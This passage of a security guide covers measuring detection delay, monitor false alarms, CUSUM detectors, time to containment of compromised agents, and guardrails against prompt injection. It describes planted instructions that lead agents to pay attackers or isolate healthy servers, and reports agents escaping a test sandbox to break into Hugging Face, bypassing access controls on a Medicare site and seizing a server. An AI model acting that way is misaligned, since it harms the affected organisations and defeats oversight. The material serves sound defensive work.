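A monitor that fires at the slightest suspicion will usually fire sooner, but more of its alerts will be false. Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 sessions a day, two of which contain a real attack. The monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions. On an average day:

false alerts = 9,998 × 0.005 ≈ 50

real alerts = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

share of alerts that are real = 1.8 ÷ 51.8 ≈ 3.5%

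Analysts would have to check about 29 alerts for each real attack. At five minutes each, checking the day's alerts would take a little over four hours. If the company made the monitor more sensitive and the false-alarm rate rose to 2%, checking them would take about 17 hours. Alerts might then fire a minute earlier, but a real one could wait hours for someone to open it, so analysts would take longer to confirm the attack.

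The unit of a false-alarm rate also needs checking, because 0.5% per step is much worse than 0.5% per session. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.5% per step would flag about 6% of harmless 13-step sessions, or more than 600 a day.

Low false alarm rates also take a lot of testing to establish. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a system that sets traps for compromised agents, measured false alarms by running AgentDojo's 97 user tasks five times each with no attack. Even if a monitor raised no alarms in those 485 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate would extend to about 0.8%, so the company with 10,000 sessions could still face nearly 80 false alerts a day. Repeating the same 97 tasks also gives less information than running 485 different ones would.

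False alarms can distort detection delay, as Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) found with coding agents in *StepShield*. They used language models to write records of agents that begin a task properly and then do something harmful, such as leaking data or creating a backdoor. Security specialists reviewed the records and the step at which each agent went wrong. The main test showed each monitor 108 harmful records and 108 matched harmless ones, one step at a time. An alert counted as timely if it came at the first harmful step or within the next three.

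| | 847 text patterns | Language-model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 86.1% | 95.4% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 77.8% | 5.6% |
| Timely alerts, as a share of harmful runs flagged | 23% | 89% |
| Average gap from first harmful step to alert | −5.0 steps | −0.4 steps |

The text patterns flagged most harmful runs, but their alerts were timely about as often as alerts at randomly chosen steps would have been (24%). Most of the patterns' alerts were false alarms, raised while the agent was still doing legitimate work in runs that later went wrong. These early alerts make the patterns look like the faster monitor by average gap alone.

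Felicia and colleagues give no credit for alerts that fire before the first harmful step. That is reasonable for their data, but too strict for prompt injection, where an alert might correctly identify the poisoned ticket before the agent pays anything. A red team should count such alerts separately, as detections before the action, rather than average them in as negative delays. It should count them only if they identify the planted text or the intended action.

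The researchers calculate that 60% of the judge's alerts would be real if 8.1% of runs were harmful, as in their larger collection. With two attacks in 10,000 daily sessions, the same error rates would produce about 560 false alerts a day, and only 0.3% of alerts would be real. The records are also artificial and cover only coding agents, so the judge might do better or worse on refunds.

### The cumulative-sum detector

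One way to cut false alarms is to wait for more evidence. The British statistician E. S. Page published a simple method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It keeps a running score S and updates it after each observation:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ measures how suspicious the latest observation is, and k is an allowance for ordinary suspicious-looking events. An alarm fires when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose xₜ is 1 for a failed tool call and 0 otherwise, k is 0.1 and h is 1. A first failure raises S to 0.9, and each successful call then lowers it by 0.1. A second failure sets off the alarm only if it comes within nine calls of the first.

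In the best-studied version, each observation adds the logarithm of how much more likely it would be from a compromised agent than from a normal one. Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 that detectors should be judged by their average delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable history before it. He showed that as false alarms become rarer, CUSUM comes as close to the shortest possible delay as any method can. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by this standard. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives bounds that lead to a useful approximation:

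delay ≈ ln(A) ÷ I

A is the average number of observations between false alarms, and I is the average evidence each observation provides once the agent is compromised. If I is 0.5, a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 tool calls has a delay of about 14 calls, while one with a false alarm per million calls has a delay of about 28. At 130,000 calls a day, the first detector raises 130 false alarms a day and the second raises one about every eight days.

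The support agent can pay a false refund in a single call, so a detector that needs 14 calls' worth of evidence is too slow to stop it. A direct check on the refund would work better. CUSUM suits attacks that unfold gradually, such as a long series of small refunds. The theory also assumes that the designer knows how a compromised agent behaves, but an attacker can change tactics.

Improving how a monitor scores evidence may reduce detection delay more than improving how it accumulates the scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied CUSUM to detecting where a model's answer starts to include invented facts. Replacing a simple scoring model with a more flexible one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens (words or parts of words), and accumulating the scores with CUSUM cut it by a further 4.5. Before comparing delays, the researchers adjusted every detector to have the same average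 time between false alarms. A red team comparing two monitors should do the same, since otherwise one may be faster only because it raises alarms more readily.

Lorden's worst-case standard is also useful for designing tests. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a paper on monitoring quantum systems, explains how a detector can look excellent if the change always comes at the start. Without the rule that S can't fall below zero, a long normal period pushes the score far down, and later evidence must first make up the deficit. Such a detector catches an immediate change quickly, but its delay after a long normal period has no upper limit. A red team should therefore place some attacks late in long sessions.

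### Monitors tuned to wall-clock time

CUSUM lowers its score once per observation, regardless of how much time has passed, whereas many monitors lower theirs as time passes. The two designs behave alike on a sensor that reports every second, but they can differ on an agent, which may take one second over an action or wait ten minutes for a manager's approval.

Modgil tested what this does to a monitor in June 2026, using 20 recorded runs in which an agent fixed software bugs. The main monitor was an unusual one. It kept a score for the agent's simulated "frustration", which rose with signs of trouble, lost half its excess every 150 seconds, and triggered an alarm whenever it stood at 0.7 or above. Modgil replayed the same actions with different intervals between them:

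| Seconds between actions | Runs in which the score reached 0.7 | Runs in which the alarm then stayed on almost constantly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The half-life explains the pattern. When actions are one second apart, the score loses about 0.5% of its excess before the next action, so it keeps climbing. When they are 60 seconds apart, it loses 24% each time and rarely builds up. A much simpler score that counted errors and decayed at the same rate also went from alarming almost constantly to not alarming at all.

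A CUSUM on the same errors fired at the same actions whatever the interval. This consistency didn't necessarily make it useful, because its allowance was 0.1 per action while errors made up between 9% and 64% of actions. In most runs, the score would therefore tend to keep rising and the alarm to keep firing. The repetition stopped with a trigger that fired only when the frustration score rose past 0.7 and couldn't fire again until the score had dropped below 0.5. This trigger fired at most three times per run in any condition. Modgil found no evidence that it fired when people would have stepped in, but only one run had human labels for comparison, and the annotators in the earlier study that supplied them had barely agreed with one another.

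In five live runs with a small, fast model, the median interval was 1.53 seconds, well within the range where the alarm stays on. The paper's corrected second version limits this finding to the setup Modgil measured, because a companion study found that larger models in a commercial coding agent acted more slowly. None of the experiments involved an attack, and the work has a single author.

Even so, it shows how a before-and-after test can mislead. If a company adds a guardrail that pauses each action for ten seconds, the interval rises from 1.5 seconds to 11.5. A monitor like Modgil's might then start missing attacks or stop raising false alarms, even though the monitor itself hasn't changed. The team would attribute this effect to the guardrail's decisions, when only the added delay caused it. The team can check by replaying the unguarded runs through the monitor with the longer intervals.

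### Attacks that nobody detects

An undetected attack has no detection time, and it is tempting to leave it out of the average. In a hypothetical test, 20 attacks succeed under each of two monitors:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Median delay among detected attacks | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Attacks detected within 15 minutes | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

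Monitor B looks three times as fast because it catches only the obvious attacks. The 12 attacks it missed may have continued to do harm until the test ended, so leaving them out removes the longest delays from the data.

The team should keep every successful attack in the data and record the missed ones as undetected when observation stopped, for example as "more than 60 minutes". The hallucination study similarly gave each missed case the longest delay possible in that text. This is better than dropping missed cases, but it makes the average delay depend on the length of the texts. A later section covers statistical methods that avoid this problem.

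Reporting the detection rate beside the delay shows what happened with Monitor B. A single figure can also combine the two, such as the share of all attacks detected within 15 minutes. Multiplying the two rates from Felicia and colleagues gives an equivalent figure, with delay measured in steps instead of minutes. The language-model judge raised a timely alert in about 85% of harmful runs, and the text patterns did so in about 20%.

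### One event, several detection dates

Two incidents in 2026 show how much the choice of end point matters outside a red-team exercise. In both, OpenAI's agents did things the company hadn't authorised while working on internal tests, although nobody had planted an injection.

In July, agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Counting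 from 11 July, Hugging Face's detection delay was at most about two days and OpenAI's was nine.

An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI's investigation, but it concerned other activity inside OpenAI's own network. Investigators found the link to the Hugging Face attack when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. A team that matched alerts to attacks by date alone would have recorded that the monitor detected the attack a day before anyone at OpenAI did.

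OpenAI had also received a warning in June. On 26 June, agents took over an internal server that distributes software packages. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to a test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. Responders did not discover that agents had gained administrator access until the server failed and a second alert fired on 5 July. The first alert came one day after the takeover, but responders took nine days to understand what had happened.

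The other incident involved a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around its access controls and retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament:

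| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the vulnerability is real | 87 |

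OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of saved agent runs, so it probably had the evidence from the first day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". The agency then took almost 36 hours to see the email, because OpenAI had sent it to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day.

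Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure one day longer than the table's. The agent got in before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The 84 days run from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

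## Measuring time to containment

Detection delay is only the first part of time to containment, because a person or software still has to act on the alert.

Researchers use "time to containment" for two measures. One is how long an incident-response agent takes to contain an intruder, for example by isolating a machine the intruder controls. The other is how long an organisation takes to contain an agent that an attacker has compromised. A SOC needs both figures, and neither predicts the other.

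### How fast an agent contains an intruder

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests response agents in a simulated company where the attack continues while the agent investigates. A language model plays the attacker but must follow a fixed sequence: send a phishing email, use the stolen credentials, move to another machine, reach the data and try to exfiltrate it. The defender has 15 steps and the incident-response agent's five tools, plus one to fetch an email and one to submit a final report. Only executed actions count, so an agent that recommends isolating a host without doing it gets no credit for containment.

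Barnes ran 40 of these simulated incidents, or episodes, for each model and took several measurements:

- The containment rate is the share of episodes in which the agent took at least one containment action.
- The false positive rate is the share in which it took at least one wrong containment action, such as isolating a healthy host.
- The time to first containment is the step at which the agent first took a containment action, whether right or wrong.
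- The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions for which the agent had first fetched trusted evidence about the target.
- The blast radius is the number of wrong containment actions for each correct one.

The original study, from January 2026, covered four models. Barnes's web post *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) adds four more, with results up to February.

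| Model | Step of first containment | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions with evidence fetched first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 4.3 | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.8 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% |
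| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.6 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% |

GPT-5.2 contained attacks more than twice as fast as Sonnet 4.5, but it took a wrong containment action in 82.5% of episodes, compared with 45% for Sonnet 4.5. One frequent mistake was isolating the second machine on the attacker's route, which some SOCs might accept as a precaution. GPT-5.2 also blocked harmless billing and HR websites, which is harder to defend.

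GPT-5.2 took about 0.45 wrong containment actions for each correct one, so the 82.5% doesn't mean that most of its actions were wrong. Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted, but the models often disrupted something healthy as well.

Waiting longer didn't reliably help. Sonnet 4.6 waited almost as long as Sonnet 4.5 and fetched evidence more often than any other model, yet it took a wrong action in 92.5% of episodes. Waiting also gives the attacker more time. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15. Those episodes have no first action to time, so its figure of 10.6 presumably covers only the other 25.

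A shorter time to containment is better only if the agent also acts on the right targets and doesn't miss attacks, because an agent that isolated every machine at step 1 would have the best possible time.

A single combined score can hide the problem again. Barnes's scoring adds 1 for each correct containment action and subtracts 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a cap, but subtracts nothing for an attack the agent fails to contain. DeepSeek had the best total of the first four models despite its 65% false positive rate. When Barnes trained a small model on this score, the model took containment actions in 75% of episodes and wrong ones in 70%.

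Every scenario also contained planted instructions. Crude ones, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions, worked in at most 7.5% of episodes. Text written in security terms, such as a fake security advisory, worked in 15% to 25% of episodes on the first four models, 42.5% on Sonnet 4.6 and 45% on Opus 4.6. An attacker can use such text to get a fast response agent to isolate a healthy server, which causes an outage without the attacker accessing the server.

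These rates may be too high because the scoring counts an injection as successful if any tool call contains text that appeared only in the planted material. An agent that merely searched the logs for a planted domain name would apparently count as compromised.

Forty episodes also leave the false positive rates uncertain, at roughly 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2. The study describes using 40 scenarios from the hardest tier but lists only 20 in that tier, so some may have run twice. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did no extended reasoning before they answered, which may have made them more careless. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more useful than the percentages.

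OpenSec measures the time to the first containment action, but an intruder with three stolen accounts still controls two after the agent resets one. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on 10 simulated break-ins to cloud-hosted systems and found that agents reliably discovered the problems that alerts pointed to but struggled to investigate further or plan a complete clean-up. A team should therefore also measure the time to the last action needed for full containment. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes recording each containment decision with its time, its actions and the exact hosts, accounts and addresses affected. Comparing these records with the true list of compromised assets would show when the agent had contained the whole intrusion and what it took offline needlessly.

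### When a compromised agent is contained

If the attacker has taken over the agent itself, Dehghantanha defines the measure as:

time to containment = time of containment − time the incident started

The survey recommends measuring time to containment in controlled drills and reporting the median along with high percentiles, to show the slowest cases. Suppose ten drills take 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 95 minutes. The median is 8 minutes, but in one drill the attacker had 95 minutes before being contained. Ten drills are far too few to estimate the slowest 5%, so a team should list all the times until it has run many more drills.

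The clock starts at the same point as for detection delay. Dehghantanha stops it at an automatic kill switch or an operator's action, which is ambiguous because a kill switch can fire without fully working. A stricter stop condition requires all of the following:

- The agent's sessions have ended, including those of any other agents it started.
- Every service refuses its credentials.
- It can't send data or requests to the outside.
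- Its queued jobs can't run.
- No agent can read the memory it stored.

The time of containment is when the last of these conditions is met. Staff should copy the queue and the memory for investigators before clearing them, and can lock both in the meantime.

Because the slowest containment step sets the time to containment, it makes sense to take all the steps at once. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance to do this from security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute. Staff or software simultaneously revoke credentials and suspend sessions, block outbound traffic, disable tools and freeze the agent's state, and restrict data while recording more of what happens. The guidance also recommends automatic circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without human confirmation when it crosses a set limit.

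The obvious first step is to kill the agent's process, but this isn't enough. The agent usually proves its identity to other systems with a token, a string of characters that a service accepts until it expires or someone revokes it. The payment system doesn't know that the process has died, so it will accept the token from anything else that holds a copy. In a variant of the refund attack described earlier, the agent has also scheduled a job on another server:

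| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | The false refund goes through |
| 10:15 | An alert identifies it |
| 10:16 | Staff kill the agent's process |
| 10:30 | The scheduled job uses the agent's token to pay a second false refund |
| 10:34 | Staff revoke the token, the last route still open |

A team that stopped the clock when the process died would report 13 minutes. The true figure is 31.

Revocation can fail too, since some services check a token only when a session opens. The safest test is to try the token and see whether the service refuses it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) did this with a gateway, software that accepts or refuses each request to a set of records. Ghifiardi gave the attacking program a valid token, which the gateway accepted at first. The program then logged in to a decoy server, which set off an alert. Within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, the gateway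 was refusing requests with that token. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests afterwards.

This is a single measurement on a small test system, though an earlier version took a similar 266 milliseconds. The gateway blocked the program for only 15 minutes and did not block the token. Another machine with a copy of the token could presumably still have used it, so the result does not meet the stop condition. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a proposal for controlling access inside companies, describes more durable containment, which in some cases only the security team can lift.

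Automatic containment can also cut off the wrong agent. In further tests by Ghifiardi, the gateway handed out fake credentials as bait and cut off any agent that used them. It stopped three attacking agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the bait. In a separate test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the bait instead and lost its access. A SOC should therefore report wrongful shutdowns alongside the time it takes to contain its own agents, just as it should report wrongly isolated hosts alongside the time an agent takes to contain an intruder.

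Some responses are too mild to count as containment. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system with four levels of response for agents on supercomputers. It can slow the agent down, cut it off from shared files, pause its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials. A slowed agent is still doing harm, and only the last level stops an attacker from reusing the captured session.

Sometimes a team can't tell whether it has contained an agent. For example, an agent might send a request to an outside company's system just before staff revoke its credentials. If that system offers no way to check or cancel the request, and the request never expires, it may still take effect later. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that the correct status in this case is "indeterminate", because the evidence would look the same whether or not the request was still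 pending.

An attack can restart from an agent's stored memory after every other route has been closed. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent that reads a false log entry listing a user called Bob as an administrator. The agent grants Bob administrator privileges and saves a note that he has them. Ending the session doesn't delete the note, so the agent trusts Bob in a later session.

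An experiment in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) suggests that this can happen often. Agents that retrieved a withdrawn policy from memory sometimes took a dangerous action and recorded the decision in a journal. A second agent, which could read the journal but not the policy, then received an ordinary question. It repeated the dangerous action in 42 of the 62 runs in which the first agent had taken it. Filtering what the second agent could read reduced this to 13 of 62.

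### A containment drill

Dehghantanha recommends regular fire drills, in which the team starts a safe but detectable incident, such as an agent stuck in a loop, and times the kill switch. A drill for the support agent could use a payment system with fake money and go as follows:

1. The team writes down the stop condition and tells the staff on duty that drills happen, but not when.
2. It gives the agent a fresh token and keeps a copy. It also adds a harmless scheduled job and a marked note in the agent's memory.
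3. It files a ticket that gets the agent to pay a false refund. If the agent resists, the team triggers the refund itself, because this drill tests the response and not the agent. The clock starts when the refund goes through.
4. It keeps filing similar tickets at a fixed rate, so that a slow response leads to measurable losses.
5. The SOC responds as it would to a real attack. The test system logs when staff request each step and when it takes effect.
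6. Every ten seconds, a test program tries all the routes. It looks up a fake order with the copied token, tries to send a message to an outside test address, and checks whether the scheduled job can run and whether a new session can read the marked note.
7. The clock stops when all the routes have closed. The program keeps trying for at least as long as the token would normally last, in case one reopens.
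8. The team restores the system and repeats the drill with other attacks and at other hours, including nights and weekends.

The test program must not alert the SOC, or it will shorten the time it is supposed to measure. One solution is to exclude its requests from the alerting rules without exempting them from the blocks. Because the program tries every ten seconds, the result is precise only to about ten seconds, which is fine for a response by people but too coarse for an automatic kill switch.

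If staff haven't contained the agent after two hours, the team may have to end the exercise. It should then record the result as "more than 120 minutes", as it does for undetected attacks.

### Agents that respond to their own incidents

People may be too slow to contain an agent that acts every few seconds. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a system that makes the agent handle its own incidents. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, each with a tool that triggers it, a description of an incident and instructions for putting things right. The system then works in a cycle:

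1. Detect: after each use of a tool, the agent checks whether any matching rule describes what has just happened.
2. Contain: if one does, the agent stops the harm, for instance by deleting a sensitive file it has copied to an unprotected folder.
3. Recover: it restores a safe state, checks that no other sensitive files are exposed and abandons the original task.
4. Write a rule: it writes a new guardrail rule that will block similar plans in future.

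The researchers tested three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one carried out household tasks in a simulated home, and one used a computer through a browser. None worked in a SOC. Adding up the paper's results for each category of risk gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and put right | Effective new rule written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 reversible incidents | 535 (94%) |
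| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Computer use | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

Xiao and colleagues also timed each stage. The check stage runs from when a rule is triggered until the agent decides that an incident has occurred, and the response stage covers both containment and recovery.

| Agent | Check | Response | Writing the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
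| Household | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 94.0 seconds |
| Computer use | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

Checking and responding together took between 17 and 38 seconds. This only approximates time to containment. The check begins only after the agent has finished using the tool, so the harm may have started earlier. The response includes recovery, so the harm may also have ended before the response did. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with industry figures for whole breaches, which often run to days or months.

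When the agents had to work out their own response instead of following remediation instructions, the computer-use agent's success rate at containing and repairing detected incidents fell from 98% to 77%, and its average response time rose from 25.9 to 34.6 seconds. The household agent also became slower and less successful. A SOC that writes its response steps in advance probably gives its agent similar help.

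The system raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks. The browser result is weak evidence, because the agent completed only 8 of the 35. Checking the rules made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

For a red team, the main weakness is that the agent judges and repairs its own conduct, possibly with an injected instruction still in its context. The incidents in these tests came from risky tasks and, for the computer-use agent, material such as phishing emails. None involved an attack designed to fool the check. The system also ends the task without revoking the agent's credentials, so it wouldn't meet the stop condition. It could still serve as a fast first response while other software, outside the agent's control, closes the remaining routes.

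### Damage before containment

Two attacks with the same time to containment can do very different amounts of harm. A team should also record the damage in units that suit the attack, such as customer records exposed, money paid or hosts taken offline. Dehghantanha's survey proposes a related measure, the expected financial loss over a fixed period, calculated by pricing every action the agent takes. Its prices cover computing costs such as storage and data transfer. A company testing a support agent should also include refunds.

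Suppose a compromised agent carries out one of three attacks, and staff contain it after either 2 or 20 minutes:

| Attack | Damage after 2 minutes | Damage after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a false £40 refund every 3 minutes | £40 | £280 |
| Isolates a healthy host every 6 minutes | 1 host | 4 hosts |
| Sends 5,000 customer records to the attacker in one call | 5,000 records | 5,000 records |

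A faster response prevents most of the damage from the first two attacks but none from the third. The isolated hosts stay offline after containment until staff reconnect them, so a team should count the hours of lost service up to recovery.

Irreversible actions were common in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. They marked 18 of the code agent's 25 incident categories as impossible to undo, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. Those categories account for 445 of the agent's 567 incidents (78%). The agent could detect such an incident within seconds and write a rule against repeating it, but couldn't reverse the harm.

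Harm can also continue outside the organisation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an incident in which a model under evaluation published a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran. Shutting the model down would not have removed the package from those systems.

For actions like these, the company has to stop the call before it takes effect, or delay the effect long enough for someone to cancel it. If the payment system held every refund for 30 minutes, a SOC that contained the agent in 20 minutes could cancel all seven false refunds.

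## What guardrails change, and at what cost

A guardrail can act on the text an agent reads, on the tool calls it proposes, or on the agent itself once something has gone wrong. This largely determines which of the three measurements it can improve:

| Guardrail | Exploit success rate | Detection delay | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data marking | Lower | No change | No change |
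| Filters on incoming text | Lower | Shorter, if a flag alerts the SOC | Little change |
| Checks on tool calls | Lower | Shorter, if a refusal alerts the SOC | Shorter, if repeated refusals suspend the agent |
| Limited permissions and data-flow control | Lower | Little change | Shorter, with fewer routes to close |
| Human approval | Lower | Shorter, if reviewers report what they refuse | Little change |
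| Monitoring with automatic shutdown | Little change | Shorter | Shorter |

Published before-and-after studies usually measure exploit success and how much guardrails impair legitimate work. They rarely time detection or containment, so the last two columns contain predictions that a red team would have to test.

Guardrails can interfere with legitimate tasks. The false rejection rate is the share of these tasks that a guardrail wrongly stops. Task completion, the share that the agent finishes, also captures less obvious damage, such as a filter deleting a delivery address the agent needs. Guardrails also add latency, because the agent has to wait for each check.

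### Ten guardrails on the same tasks

Ma and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They ran the same AgentDojo tasks and attacks with no guardrail and with each of ten guardrails. The results for GPT-4o-mini are the most informative, because it was the easiest of their models to attack and so left the most room for a guardrail to help:

| Guardrail | Kind | Tasks completed, no attack | Success, fixed attack | Success, generated attacks |
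|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Instruction | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Data marking | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limited permissions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
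| DRIFT | Limited permissions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Data-flow control | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Data-flow control | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each of the 57 tasks is worth 1.8 percentage points of completion, so the apparent drop in completion with DataFilter is a single task. The generated attacks come from AutoDojo's short search, and a more persistent attacker would probably do better. Some of the researchers also helped develop PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE, although PIGuard did not perform well in their results.

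### Instructions and data marking

The guardrail in this comparison that needs the fewest resources is a one-sentence reminder, placed before everything a tool returns, that tells the agent not to carry out instructions in the text that follows. Spotlighting puts markers around the same text, and the developer's prompt tells the agent never to obey anything between them. Both rely on the model's training to follow the developer over the data, so they should work better on models where that training is stronger.

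The results fit that expectation. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a newer model, the reminder cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 22.6% to 4.9% and of generated attacks from 16.5% to 5.9%. Task completion stayed at 89.5%. PIGuard did worse on the same model. Generated attacks succeeded in 10.5% of cases, and task completion fell to 45.6%. A company should therefore try a reminder before it pays for a filter, and count it as a separate guardrail in its tests.

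A SOC shouldn't rely on spotlighting instructions alone, because the agent still reads the attacker's text and nothing prevents a harmful tool call if the model follows it. The much longer attack search by Nasr and colleagues beat spotlighting 99% of the time. Instructions also produce no alert, so they can't help the SOC notice an attack sooner.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter checks text before it reaches the agent. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers that score how much a passage resembles an injection. Ma and colleagues used them to score each sentence of a tool's output and delete the suspicious ones. DataFilter is a language model that takes the user's request and the tool's output and returns the output without the instructions it classifies as injected.

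On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model, the PIGuard filter was a poor tradeoff even though it stopped the fixed attack. That attack succeeded in under 10% of cases with no guardrail and in 0.0% with PIGuard, but task completion fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The agent lost 20 of the 51 tasks it could previously finish because the filter also removed harmless content it needed. Generated attacks still succeeded against PIGuard in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% of banking cases, both higher than the fixed attack's success rate with no filter.

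These attacks got through because they didn't read like instructions. In one case, the planted text looked like ordinary billing information, and the agent paid the attacker while doing what the user had asked. Loosely worded requests make such attacks easier. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, generated attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document and in 17.3% where the user specified everything.

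Dingeto and Leeney trained a filter specifically on what business applications return to agents. Their AgentRedGuard is a classifier with 142 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, and it withholds any response it scores above 0.5. To test it, they took the scenarios in which an attack had worked at least once without a guardrail and replayed the same planted text with the filter off and on:

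| Agent | Scenarios | Success, filter off | Success, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 163 | 87.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 154 | 85.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 174 | 87.9% | 10.9% |

Only the filter changed, so the comparison is well controlled, and a reduction of 75 to 77 percentage points is large. But it applies only to attacks that had already worked. Across all 215 scenarios, the reduction for Haiku would be about 58 points if the other attacks still failed.

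The attacks were also similar to those in the filter's training data. Two Claude models wrote the training attacks, and the filter learned recurring signs of them, such as official-looking compliance notices. It caught 99.2% of 133 attacks on applications left out of its training, compared with 85.5% of attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those written by Gemini 3 Flash. No attacker tried to rewrite its text to get past the filter, so the filter's performance against such attempts is unknown.

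AgentRedGuard seems to raise few false alarms and add little delay. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses from realistic runs and one on 404 artificial ones, and it added a median of 39 milliseconds per response. But 110 responses are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 responses per task would hit at least one false alarm in about 42% of tasks. The study's table of results with the filter omits the task-completion rate, which would have shown whether false alarms matter in practice. Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, so an independent test would be valuable.

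In a second comparison, two filters stopped the same number of attacks, but the agent completed far more of the users' tasks with one than with the other. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, started with 40 AgentDojo cases that never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, with or without a guardrail. They had a language model rewrite each case so that the planted text stayed on the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of the agent's work without changing which tools it used. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no guardrail and in 7.5% with either filter. During these attacks, the agent completed 40% of the users' tasks with a small classifier and 90% with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions.

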